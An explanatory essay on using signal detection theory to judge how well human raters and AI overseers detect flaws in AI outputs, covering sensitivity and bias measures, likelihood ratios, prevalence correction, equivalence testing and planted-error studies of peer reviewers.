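# What it means when human raters find no flaws in AI outputs

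## How to measure whether raters can tell flawed from sound

People who build or rely on AI systems use human judgment to assess their outputs. A rater is anyone who judges an AI output, such as a paid annotator, an expert reviewer or an ordinary reader. A flaw is a defect that makes an output worse by some stated standard, such as a false statement, a bug in a program or a gap in a proof. Machine authorship does not count as a flaw. Raters often report finding no flaws. The value of such a report depends on whether they could have noticed a flaw if there had been one. Psychologists have had a way to measure this ability since the 1950s.

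Suppose a reviewer reads 100 answers from an AI system and gives each one a clean verdict, meaning a report that it has no flaw. The answers may all be sound. Or 30 of them may contain false statements on a subject the reviewer doesn't know well. Or the reviewer may have felt uneasy about a dozen but flags an answer only when certain. All three cases produce zero flags out of 100, and reviewing another 100 answers of the same kind would not help tell them apart.

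It would help to test raters on outputs with a known ground truth, meaning an independently established answer to whether each output has a flaw. Flagging a flawed output is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a sound output is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct pass. Two proportions contain all the information in these four counts: the hit rate H (hits divided by the number of flawed outputs) and the false-alarm rate F (false alarms divided by the number of sound outputs). The test needs both flawed and sound outputs, because a rater who flags everything would look perfect on a set of only flawed outputs, and a rater who passes everything would look perfect on a set of only sound ones.

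### Evidence and a threshold

Signal detection theory is a model of how people make such judgments from uncertain evidence. It represents the rater's suspicion of each output as a number. Flawed outputs arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, but both vary. For example, clumsy wording can make a true answer look wrong, and fluent wording can make a false one look fine. The values form two overlapping bell curves when plotted, with the curve for flawed outputs further to the right. The rater flags any output that arouses more suspicion than some threshold. H is the share of flawed outputs above the threshold, and F is the share of sound outputs above it.

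Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and raising it lowers both. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out, the hit rate can go up while the false-alarm rate goes down only if the two curves overlap less. So the model has two quantities to estimate. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the curves. Response bias, written c for "criterion", is the position of the threshold:

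d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion p into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.5) = 0, while z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. In Excel, the function is NORMSINV.

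z(H) is the distance from the threshold up to the middle of the flawed curve, and z(F) is the distance from the threshold up to the middle of the sound curve. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels the threshold and leaves the distance between the middles of the two curves. A d′ of 0 means that the curves coincide and the rater cannot tell flawed outputs from sound ones. At a d′ of 2, a rater with a threshold halfway between the curves catches 84% of the flawed outputs and wrongly flags 16% of the sound ones.

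The formula for c gives how far the threshold is from that halfway point. With flagging as the response, a positive c means the rater is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means the rater flags readily. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign, which swaps the meanings of positive and negative values.

### Three raters

Three raters each judge the same 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs.

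| Rater | Flawed outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Percent correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 65 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 65 | 0.84 | +0.42 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 50 | 0 | +0.84 |

Raters A and B have the same d′, 0.84. For rater A, d′ = z(0.8) − z(0.5) = 0.84 − 0, and for rater B, d′ = z(0.5) − z(0.2) = 0 + 0.84.

A and B are equally good at telling flawed outputs from sound ones, although a count of flaws found favors A, 80 to 50. A also flagged half of the sound outputs, and B would produce exactly A's figures by lowering the threshold for flagging. C's 20 catches show no ability to tell flawed from sound, since C flags a fifth of the outputs of either kind.

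Percent correct depends on a rater's threshold and on the base rate, the share of outputs in a set that are flawed. It puts A and B level and C at chance here because the test has an even mix and A's and B's thresholds happen to lie equally far from the halfway point. A fourth rater with the same sensitivity as A and B, who flags 95 of the flawed outputs and 79 of the sound ones, gets only 58% right. If only 10 of 100 outputs were flawed, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give about 53% correct for A, 77% for B and 74% for C. C, who cannot see flaws at all, would score higher than A, and someone who passed everything without reading it would score 90%.

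### Why d′ belongs to a rater and a set of outputs together

Suppose that rater B, who caught 50 of 100 flawed outputs in the morning, catches only 34 of 100 in the afternoon. If B's false alarms have also dropped, from 20 to about 10, then d′ is still 0.84 and B has only become more reluctant to flag. If they have stayed at 20, d′ has halved to 0.42, which means B has become worse at telling flawed outputs from sound ones.

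The right remedy depends on whether raters have lost sensitivity or changed their response bias. Quality-control inspectors in factories often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the cause is usually a change in response bias, which calls for remedies that would not work against a loss of sensitivity. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists classified the same X-ray differently. The profession found this disturbing until researchers traced part of the disagreement to different thresholds for calling an image positive. Radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a low threshold first and re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold.

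If B's sensitivity really has halved, the figures don't show why. B may be tired, or the afternoon's outputs may contain subtler flaws. Either would lower d′, which is the gap between the two curves divided by their spread. A tired or inexpert rater has noisier impressions, which widen the spread, while subtler flaws arouse less suspicion, which narrows the gap. To find the cause, the tester would have to test B in the afternoon on more flaws like the morning's, or give the afternoon's outputs to a fresh rater.

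A reviewer's d′ therefore means little unless we name the outputs it was measured on. A score from a test on crude arithmetic slips does not measure how well the reviewer detects plausible misreadings of a source. The same team doing the same work can also become less sensitive if a new model makes errors that look more like correct answers.

### Rates of zero, rating scales and choices between two outputs

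Return to the reviewer who passes everything, this time on a test of 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs. H and F are both 0, and z(0) is minus infinity, so the formulas break down. Stanislaw and Todorov report that most researchers set d′ to 0 in this situation. They also describe two corrections for extreme rates:

- The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and adds 1 to the number of flawed outputs and to the number of sound outputs, before anyone computes the rates.
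- The more common correction replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of outputs of that kind. It gives biased estimates of sensitivity.

Under the log-linear correction, the reviewer has a d′ of 0 and a c of about 2.58. That zero is a convention and doesn't prove that the reviewer can't detect the flaws. A rater with a d′ of 1 and an extremely high threshold (a c of 3) would flag about one flawed output in 160, and would pass all 200 outputs in the test more often than not. Corrected values also depend on the size of the test. Under the more common correction, a rater who flags 20 of 100 flawed outputs and none of 100 sound ones has a d′ of 1.73. If the test had only 10 sound outputs and the rater still flagged none of them, the d′ would be 0.80.

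When a rater's threshold for flagging is very high, a tester can still measure sensitivity by asking for more than a yes or no, such as a suspicion score from 1 to 6 for each output. Counting only the 6s as flags gives one pair of H and F, counting the 5s and 6s gives another, and so on down the scale, for five pairs in all. Each pair corresponds to a different threshold in the same rater. A plot of H against F for all possible thresholds is called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Raters A and B lie on the same curve, with A further up and to the right. C lies on the diagonal, where H equals F. The area under the curve measures sensitivity independently of the threshold. It runs from 0.5 for a rater who cannot discriminate to 1 for a perfect one, and is about 0.72 for A and B.

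The other method is to show the rater two outputs, one flawed and one sound, and ask which is flawed. The rater now compares two amounts of suspicion with each other, so no threshold comes into it, and as long as the rater has no habit of favouring one position, percent correct is a fair measure of sensitivity. But the formula changes:

proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ is the reverse of z, and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The √2 is there because both outputs contribute random variation, and the difference between two independent values, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of √2. For raters A and B, the formula gives 72%. This equals the area under their ROC curve because that area is the share of such pairs that a rater gets right.

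Confusing the two designs leads to mistakes. A rater with a d′ of 0.84 gets 72% right when choosing between two outputs, but at most 66% right when judging an even mix of flawed and sound outputs one at a time. A reader comparing those percentages might conclude that one group of raters was better at telling flawed from sound. Putting the 72% into the single-item formula, as a hit rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 28%, would give a d′ of 1.19, which is too high by a factor of √2.

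### From radar operators to human oversight of AI

Signal detection theory came out of military engineering. Radar and sonar operators have to pick weak signals out of a cluttered background, and after the Second World War the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan studied how people do it (Acoustics Today, 2015). Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers there on ideal signal detectors. Their colleague Spike Tanner applied the ideas to psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli (Acoustics Today, 2021). David Green and John Swets extended Tanner's work, and their book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966) became the standard text. Researchers have since used the theory to study medical diagnosis, lie detection and jury verdicts. In the jury research, instructions about reasonable doubt affected jurors' willingness to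 convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to the people who supervise AI. They argue that effective human oversight, which laws and ethical guidelines in many countries call for in high-risk settings, depends on reliably detecting errors, including both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They define sensitivity as how well an overseer can detect errors, and response bias as the overseer's tendency to report an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence for it. They then identify factors that affect each, and group them into features of the task, the system and the person.

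Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, restates the standard result from psychophysics that changing the payoffs shifts the threshold, c, but not d′, while degrading the stimulus lowers d′. An employer who penalises overseers for needless interruptions should therefore expect a higher threshold and fewer flags of every kind, and can undo that by changing the penalty. An overseer who lacks the information to recognise an error is like rater C. Urging C to flag more might raise the rate from 20 flags per hundred to 60, but the increase would be the same for flawed and sound outputs.

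For inaccurate outputs, the ground truth is conceptually simple, since a scan either shows a haemorrhage or does not. Unfairness is harder because, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out, nobody can measure whether raters detect it without first choosing a standard of fairness. For a system that shortlists job applicants, one standard might require it to shortlist the same proportion of male and female applicants, and another the same proportion of *qualified* male and female applicants. If qualifications are more common among one sex, a shortlist can meet one standard and violate the other, so the same flag from a rater would count as a hit or a false alarm depending on the standard chosen.

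Changing the standard of fairness can change d′ drastically. An overseer who flags 50 of 100 decisions that are unfair by one standard and 20 of 100 that are fair by it, the same rates as rater B, has a d′ of 0.84. If a different standard regroups the same 200 decisions so that 35 of the 70 flags fall in each group of 100, d′ drops to 0, even though the overseer's flags haven't changed. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, add that choosing a standard is unavoidable, because the various definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once.

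That paper concerns Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about the tendency to trust machines too much, and has a stop button. Or the auditor could run a study in which overseers monitor a system for a set time, and see whether they detect the faulty outputs and override the decisions that should be overridden. Langer, Lazar and Baum acknowledge that such studies are expensive and may not transfer from one setting to another, and they suggest combining the two approaches. Only the study yields a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and an overseer could meet every item on the checklist while being unable to tell faulty outputs from sound ones (a d′ of 0).

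Error detection is also only part of oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) place it between handover, where a person takes control when the system fails, and the more demanding aim of synergy, where person and system together do better than either alone. They write that successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. The measure d′ combines the first two in one number.

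Employers may soon encounter the theory in recruitment. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses it to model the checking tasks in work tests that let candidates use an AI assistant.

### Limits of the model

The formula for d′ assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. If flawed outputs vary more in how suspicious they look than sound ones do, d′ no longer separates sensitivity from bias. Suppose the flawed curve is 25% wider than the sound curve and is centered one sound-curve standard deviation to its right. A rater whose threshold is at the middle of the sound curve has an H of 79% and an F of 50%, for a d′ of 0.80. If the same rater only becomes less willing to flag, and so uses a much higher threshold, H might fall to 34% and F to 7%, which would raise d′ to 1.10.

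A width ratio of that size is typical of recognition memory, the ability to tell studied items from new ones. In *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of memory experiments comparing conditions with identical true sensitivity but different bias. The common measures, including d′ and the equivalent of percent correct, repeatedly showed differences in sensitivity that did not exist. In earlier simulations that Levi and colleagues set out to replicate, the rate of false findings climbed towards 100% as the number of participants and trials grew, so a spurious result of this kind will replicate reliably.

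Their remedy is a measure called d_a:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

Here s is the width of the sound curve divided by the width of the flawed curve. In the example above, s is 0.8 and d_a is 0.88 at both thresholds. Yes-or-no verdicts alone can't be used to estimate s, which requires suspicion scores or some other way of getting several thresholds from each rater. Many studies of AI outputs collect only a single verdict per output. In those studies, a small difference in d′ between two groups with very different false-alarm rates is weak evidence that the groups differ in sensitivity. A d′ near zero is easier to interpret, at least when the rater flags a fair number of outputs, because it means H and F are nearly equal, so the flags carry almost no information at that threshold about which outputs are flawed.

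The model also puts all flaws on one scale of suspicion, although real flaws differ in kind. For example, a rater might review 100 sound answers and 100 flawed ones, 50 with an arithmetic slip and 50 with an invented citation. A rater who checks the sums but never looks up a reference might flag 48 of the slips, 2 of the invented citations and 4 of the sound answers. Their d′ would be 3.5 for the slips and 0 for the citations, but the pooled hit rate of 50% and pooled d′ of 1.75 would suggest a fairly capable rater. Planting known errors therefore measures only how well raters detect errors of the planted kind. This rater's high score on arithmetic would be no reason to trust their clean verdict on an answer full of references.

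## When finding no flaw is evidence that there is none

A clean verdict is evidence that an output is sound only if the rater would have been less likely to pass a flawed one. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, puts a number on this. Write the chance of a flaw as odds, so that a 30% chance becomes 30 to 70. A clean verdict multiplies those odds by

(1 − H)/(1 − F)

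The likelihood ratio is the chance that the rater passes a flawed output divided by the chance that the rater passes a sound one. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more strongly a pass suggests that the output is sound, and at 1 a pass is no evidence either way.

Take 1,000 answers from an AI system, 300 of them flawed, and a rater who wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones (F = 0.1). This rater passes 630 of the 700 sound answers. The number of flawed answers that get through with them depends on H:

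| H | Flawed answers passed | All answers passed | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a passed answer is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 690 | 0.22 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 210 | 840 | 0.78 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 270 | 900 | 1 | 30% |

In the bottom row, H equals F, so the rater's work has changed nothing. Someone who receives a single passed answer can't tell which row it came from, because an unflagged answer looks the same in every row.

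How informative a clean verdict is depends on the rater's threshold as well as their d′. Raters A and B in the previous section were equally sensitive, but A, who flags more readily, has a likelihood ratio of 0.4, while B has a ratio of 0.625. If 30% of outputs are flawed, an output that A passes still has a 15% chance of containing a flaw, compared with 21% for B. For a rater with a d′ of 1 and an extremely high threshold (a c of 3), the ratio is 0.99. This rater has a fair ability to see flaws but almost never flags anything, so a pass from them is almost no evidence that an output is flawless.

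As with percent correct, a low base rate can make a rater's track record misleading. Suppose only 3% of answers are flawed. Of the answers passed by a rater who can't see flaws, 97% will be fine, compared with about 99.3% for a rater with an H of 0.8 and an F of 0.1.

Raters' scores often leave the likelihood ratio unknown. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed scores from an OpenAI study in which 15 trained raters scored news article summaries, most of them written by AI models. Most of the raters rarely used the lower end of the seven-point scale and often gave the top score, especially for factual accuracy and coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish write that the summaries might have been that good, or the raters might have been unable to tell the score levels apart.

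### Raters who miss the same flaws

One remedy is to ask a second rater. If that rater also has an H of 0.8 and an F of 0.1, and makes mistakes independently of the first, a second clean verdict multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.22 again. Of the 300 flawed answers, the first rater passes 60 and the second passes 12 of those. An answer that both raters pass has about a 2% chance of being flawed. But if the second rater always misses the same flaws and raises the same false alarms as the first, the second verdict adds no information and the chance stays at 9%.

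Real raters probably fall somewhere in between. Some flaws are easy for everyone to see, and others are invisible to everyone, such as an invented citation when nobody looks up references. Suppose a tenth of the flaws are invisible and each rater independently catches eight-ninths of the rest, which again makes H 0.8. Two clean verdicts now leave about a 6% chance that an answer is flawed, but ten raise it to 11%. The 30 answers with invisible flaws pass every check, while each new rater's false alarms remove more of the sound answers, until only 244 of the 700 have ten clean verdicts. After the second rater, a different kind of check, such as looking up the references, would be a better use of effort.

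Even careful raters working separately miss things. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Two annotators independently read 80 of its simulated conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one annotator had missed a genuine defect. Comparing their results can't show how many defects both of them missed.

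Statistical adjustment doesn't remove this problem. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a statistical model that estimates how severe each rater is and corrects the scores for it. After the correction, two AI models trained on human feedback moved ahead of every other source of summaries, including the human writers. The correction deals with something close to response bias. But it infers the quality of a summary from the raters' scores, so an error that all of the raters overlooked would make the summary look better than it is.

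The rater's H can also be lower on the outputs that matter than it was in the test. This happens when someone selects outputs because they pass this rater, since the remaining flaws are then mostly ones the rater can't see.

### Estimating the share of flawed outputs

Developers often want to know what share of a whole batch is flawed. The share that raters flag is a poor guide, because it leaves out the misses and includes the false alarms. If π is the true share of flawed outputs, then

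flag rate = π·H + (1 − π)·F

and solving for π gives

π = (flag rate − F)/(H − F)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests in epidemiology, and researchers now apply it to language models that grade other models' outputs. In the batch of 1,000 answers, the rater with an H of 0.8 flags 31%, so the estimated share of flawed answers is (0.31 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.3. The rater with an H of 0.3 flags only 16%, but the correction again gives 0.3. The rater whose H and F are both 0.1 flags 10% of any batch, so its flag rate contains no information about the share of flawed answers, and the formula gives 0/0.

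The estimate gets bad well before H reaches F. Dividing by H − F multiplies any error in the flag rate by 1.4 for the first rater and by 5 for the second. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the total uncertainty. Rewritten for flags, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + π²·H(1 − H)/m₁ + (1 − π)²·F(1 − F)/m₀] / (H − F)²

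Here r is the flag rate, n is the number of outputs in the batch, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of flawed and sound outputs in the test that measured H and F. If that test had 100 of each, the 95% interval for the share of flawed outputs runs from 22% to 38% for the first rater and from 3% to 57% for the second. Having the second rater judge more outputs would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimates of H and F. Even with an unlimited batch, it would run from 5% to 55%.

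Researchers have had this problem in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to an AI judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used the correction to compare two test conditions, with 48 labelled examples for each. The correction reduced the difference from 11 percentage points to 3, with an interval from −15 to +20.

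H and F can also change with the system that produces the outputs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the model Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions. H − F was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5, but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3, with an interval that included zero. Applying the result from Qwen's answers to Gemma's would therefore greatly overestimate the judge's ability. In Fiedler's tests, using one set of error rates for two models could even produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

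If a batch has no flags at all, the formula gives zero or a negative number, however many flaws the batch contains. In one batch of 100 conversations with the ordering agent, the automated pass/fail check flagged none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Zhang and colleagues looked at the code and found that the check could not respond to poor quality, because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A separate AI judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check did not use them.

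Zhang and colleagues conclude that, without independent human data, a rate of zero from such a check puts no limit on the true rate of defects. Separately measuring H, the share of flawed outputs that the rater flags, would supply a limit. If a rater flags none of n outputs, we can be 95% confident that their underlying flag rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a standard formula that Peh and colleagues use to screen out exam questions that AI can pass alone. For 100 outputs, this limit is about 3%. The flag rate is at least π·H, where π is the share of outputs that are flawed, so π is at most 3% divided by H. That is about 4% for an H of 0.8, 10% for an H of 0.3, and almost 100% for an H of 0.03.

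### Who made it, what is wrong with it, and do people like it?

The H and F in these formulas have to be rates for detecting *flaws*. Many of the studies that people cite about AI quality instead tested whether people can tell who made an output, or whether they like it, and then drew conclusions about whether it is good.

Telling who made something and finding what is wrong with it are separate abilities. If human and AI writers got the same proportion of their facts wrong, in the same ways, a perfect fact-checker would catch every error and still be unable to tell which texts were AI-written. Another reader might sort the texts perfectly by recognising phrases that chatbots often use, without noticing a single false statement. When raters can't distinguish AI outputs from human ones, the most we can infer is that the two are alike in the features those raters noticed and associated with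 AI, and the human work may itself be full of flaws.

One small study shows how easy it is to confuse whether raters can identify an AI output, whether they prefer it, and whether it works. In *Acceptance and trust in AI-generated exercise plans among recreational athletes*, Wachholz, Manno and colleagues (2025) showed six elite-sport coaches two half-marathon training plans for a beginner, one by ChatGPT and one by an experienced running coach. All six thought the AI plan suited the athlete better, mainly because it was simpler. Four correctly identified the AI plan. Wachholz and colleagues write that coaches are "often unable to distinguish" such plans, and that AI plans could therefore match the standards of experienced coaches. But the coaches' preference is better evidence for that conclusion than the two wrong guesses about authorship. One coach also found that the human plan's training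 volumes were too high for a beginner. Neither the preference nor the guesses show whether a beginner who followed the AI plan would finish the race uninjured.

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of whether people can identify AI-generated text, images and voices, and ends by questioning whether that ability should matter for how we judge content. Several of the studies concern the personal statements that applicants write for medical training programmes. Evaluators often mistook AI-written statements for human work and thought them better. Ramos argues that selectors should never have treated polished prose as a sign of a good candidate, and should look for verifiable facts about what the candidate has done. For scientific papers, he says, checking the methods and results is the same job whoever wrote the text. Peh and colleagues would likewise grade the finished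 work in work tests regardless of who drafted it, partly because markers can't reliably detect authorship and partly because penalising AI drafts would reward rewriting over judgment.

Authorship sometimes affects whether an output is flawed. A restaurant review implies that the writer ate there. If an AI system invented the visit, the review is false, and a reader who takes it for a customer's work has missed a flaw. The flaw is the false claim about the meal, so a person paid to invent the same review would have produced it too.

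### When approval is part of quality

Whether people like an output can be a direct measure of its quality. A joke is supposed to make its audience laugh. If children enjoy a bedtime story and find nothing wrong with it, no hidden fact about the story could show that they were mistaken to enjoy it. When quality is simply how the audience responds, the audience's failure to find fault is part of what makes the output good, not just evidence of some other property that a better-informed rater might find missing.

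But the raters' approval of a story is only a sample of the response that matters, so the usual worries about small and unrepresentative samples still apply. The raters may differ from the people who will read the story, and a story that pleases on first reading may seem stale after twenty others like it.

A chatbot's answer can be wrong even if every reader approves of it. If the answer gives a drug dose, for example, the readers' approval is evidence that the dose is right only to the extent that they would have noticed a wrong one.

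A sceptic could object that people decide what counts as correct, too. In the studies above, Lee and colleagues define a model's true accuracy as the share of its responses that humans judge correct, and Zhang and colleagues count a defect only when a human reviewer confirms it. If a flaw is just something that better or more patient raters would object to, then correctness also depends on how an output strikes people, and the only difference from a joke is which people we ask.

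I think this is a serious objection, because for many outputs human judgment is the only way to find out what is true. But the objection relies on some raters being better than others, and for correctness we need to explain what they are better at. A pharmacist judges a dose better than a passer-by because the pharmacist's verdicts track what the drug does to patients. If all pharmacists had the dose wrong, patients would still come to harm, and the profession would have to change its view. A joke has no comparable outcome that could show the audience was wrong to laugh. Even if we defined correctness as whatever ideal raters would agree on, the verdicts of actual raters would only be evidence of what ideal raters would say. We would still need to know the miss rate, which is how often actual raters pass outputs that ideal raters would reject.

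Raters' reactions can settle whether an output meets some standards but not others, and one output often has to meet both kinds. Patients' reactions can settle whether a leaflet about a medicine is reassuring and easy to read, but not whether the dose is right. A single rating of "overall quality" mixes the two kinds, so a high score may reflect only the first.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show equivalence

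Researchers often argue that AI outputs are as good as human ones, or that raters can't tell them apart, because a statistical test found no significant difference. A non-significant result means the data did not give strong evidence of a difference. There may be no difference worth caring about, or the study may have been too small or noisy to find one. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 psychology articles that discussed a non-significant result. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treat it as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly raise the possibility that the study missed a real effect.

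A non-significant result is also a kind of clean verdict, and a study has its own hit rate, which statisticians call its power. With a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, the six coaches would have beaten chance significantly only if all six had picked the AI plan. If each coach could pick it 80% of the time, that would happen in just 26% of such studies. The actual result, four out of six, has a 23% chance if the coaches are guessing and a 25% chance if they are 80% accurate, so it is almost useless for deciding between the two.

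Ramos's review contains several results of this kind. Of its 30 studies, 17 explicitly reported a lack of confidence that people could beat chance, with accuracy from 28% to 67%. Three of those 17 had six, seven and eight raters. Another six studies concluded that people can tell, with accuracy from 61% up. The 67% came from the six coaches, while the 61% came from 250 people judging faces, which was enough people to distinguish their lower accuracy from guessing.

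Ramos also calculated an interval for each of 34 accuracy estimates. Eight intervals were entirely above 50%, one was entirely below, and the other 25 included 50%. Some of those 25 are good evidence that people are near chance, but others are too wide to be much evidence of anything. For example, the interval for 20 surgeons who identified 54% of manuscripts correctly runs from about 33% to 73%.

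The intervals are also rough, because Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size, as if each rater had given a single right or wrong answer. When each rater judges many items, this usually makes the interval too wide. Counting every judgment as independent would tend to make it too narrow, since some raters are better than others and they often judge the same items. A proper analysis needs each rater's own results, which most of the studies did not report. The lowest figure, 28%, has a different problem. It appears to be a hit rate, the share of machine translations that language instructors recognised as such. Someone who guessed "machine" at random 28% of the time would match it, so it doesn't show that the instructors did worse than chance.

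Researchers who want to show that a difference is negligible can use an equivalence test. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the most common method, two one-sided tests. Researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter in practice, ideally before they see the data. They then test, in each direction, whether they can reject a difference larger than that. If they can reject both, they conclude that the two things are equivalent for practical purposes. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the chosen bounds. Drug regulators use the same approach for generic medicines, where the interval for the ratio between the generic and the original must lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

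The result of an ordinary significance test doesn't determine the result of an equivalence test. A huge study might find that raters can tell two kinds of output apart significantly better than chance, but by too little to matter. A tiny study might establish neither a difference nor equivalence.

*Re-evaluating the role of personal statements in pediatric residency admissions* (Curry, Kirpalani and colleagues, 2025) is an example of the second kind. Four paediatricians each scored 15 AI-written and 15 human-written personal statements out of 10 and guessed who had written them. The scores did not differ significantly, and Curry and colleagues call the AI statements "indistinguishable" from the human ones. Among the statements whose source the raters guessed correctly, the estimated difference in score was 0.65 points, with a 90% interval that reaches about 1.4. This result doesn't rule out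 a difference of one point, which could matter to a selection committee.

The averages also don't show how much two of the raters disagreed about the same 30 statements. On average, one scored the AI statements 1.1 points higher than the human ones, and the other scored them 2.1 points lower. Scores this inconsistent can hide any real difference in quality, and the two raters may not have been measuring the same thing.

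### Confidence intervals on d′

The same reasoning applies to sensitivity. A d′ near zero suggests that raters can't see the flaws, but only if the test was long enough to have shown that they could. An approximate formula for the squared standard error of d′ is

H(1 − H)/(n₁·φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F)/(n₀·φ(z(F))²)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of flawed and sound outputs and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

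For rater B, who flagged 50 of 100 flawed outputs and 20 of 100 sound ones, the interval around the d′ of 0.84 runs from 0.47 to 1.21. If B had flagged 5 of 10 and 2 of 10, the d′ would be the same but the interval would run from −0.34 to 2.02. The smaller test can't rule out that B can't distinguish flawed outputs from sound ones, or that B has a d′ of 2.

We can do a similar calculation for the paediatricians, who were trying to detect AI authorship. They were right in 70 of 120 judgments, or 58%. If their thresholds were halfway between the two curves, that corresponds to a d′ of 0.42, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.87. So the data are compatible with both no ability and an ability equal to rater B's. This interval treats the 120 judgments as independent, but they came from only four people, who individually got between 47% and 67% right. The uncertainty about paediatricians in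 general is therefore even greater.

A tester could show that raters are practically blind to a kind of flaw by showing that their d′, which measures how well they distinguish flawed outputs from sound ones, lies within ±0.2. At a d′ of 0.2, a rater with no bias toward either verdict flags 54% of flawed outputs and 46% of sound ones, and a clean verdict lowers a 30% chance of a flaw only to 27%. Even if the measured d′ were exactly zero, the tester would need at least 213 flawed and 213 sound outputs for the 90% confidence interval to fit within those bounds. To have an 80% chance of getting such an interval when the true d′ is zero, the tester would need about 670 of each.

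## Planted errors in scientific papers and code

A tester can measure reviewers' hit rate directly by planting errors of known kinds in known places in a paper or piece of code, then counting how many the reviewers report. The tester already knows what the errors are, so nobody needs a better reviewer to supply the ground truth. Medical journals tested their human reviewers this way in the 1990s.

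### What human reviewers caught

In a study that Fiona Godlee and colleagues published in 1998, the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) inserted eight errors into a paper and sent it to its reviewers. Richard Smith, who edited the journal, later wrote that it went to 300 people, none of whom spotted more than five errors. One of them, Trisha Greenhalgh, replied in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had reported three fatal flaws, told the journal the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they didn't ask for one. The experiment counted only what reviewers reported, so any planted error that Greenhalgh saw but left out counted as a miss.

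*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analyses a larger experiment with 607 BMJ reviewers. The journal took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each. It sent the papers out several months apart. On average, reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%).

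Reviewers differed a lot in how many errors they reported. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If all the reviewers had been equally good and had caught each error independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. So some reviewers tended to report many of the errors and others hardly any, and an editor who knows only the average can't tell which kind has sent in a favourable report.

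In an earlier report on the same trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues accept that some reviewers may have stopped once they had enough to condemn a paper, as Greenhalgh did. This is unlikely to explain most of the misses, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, yet they reported fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

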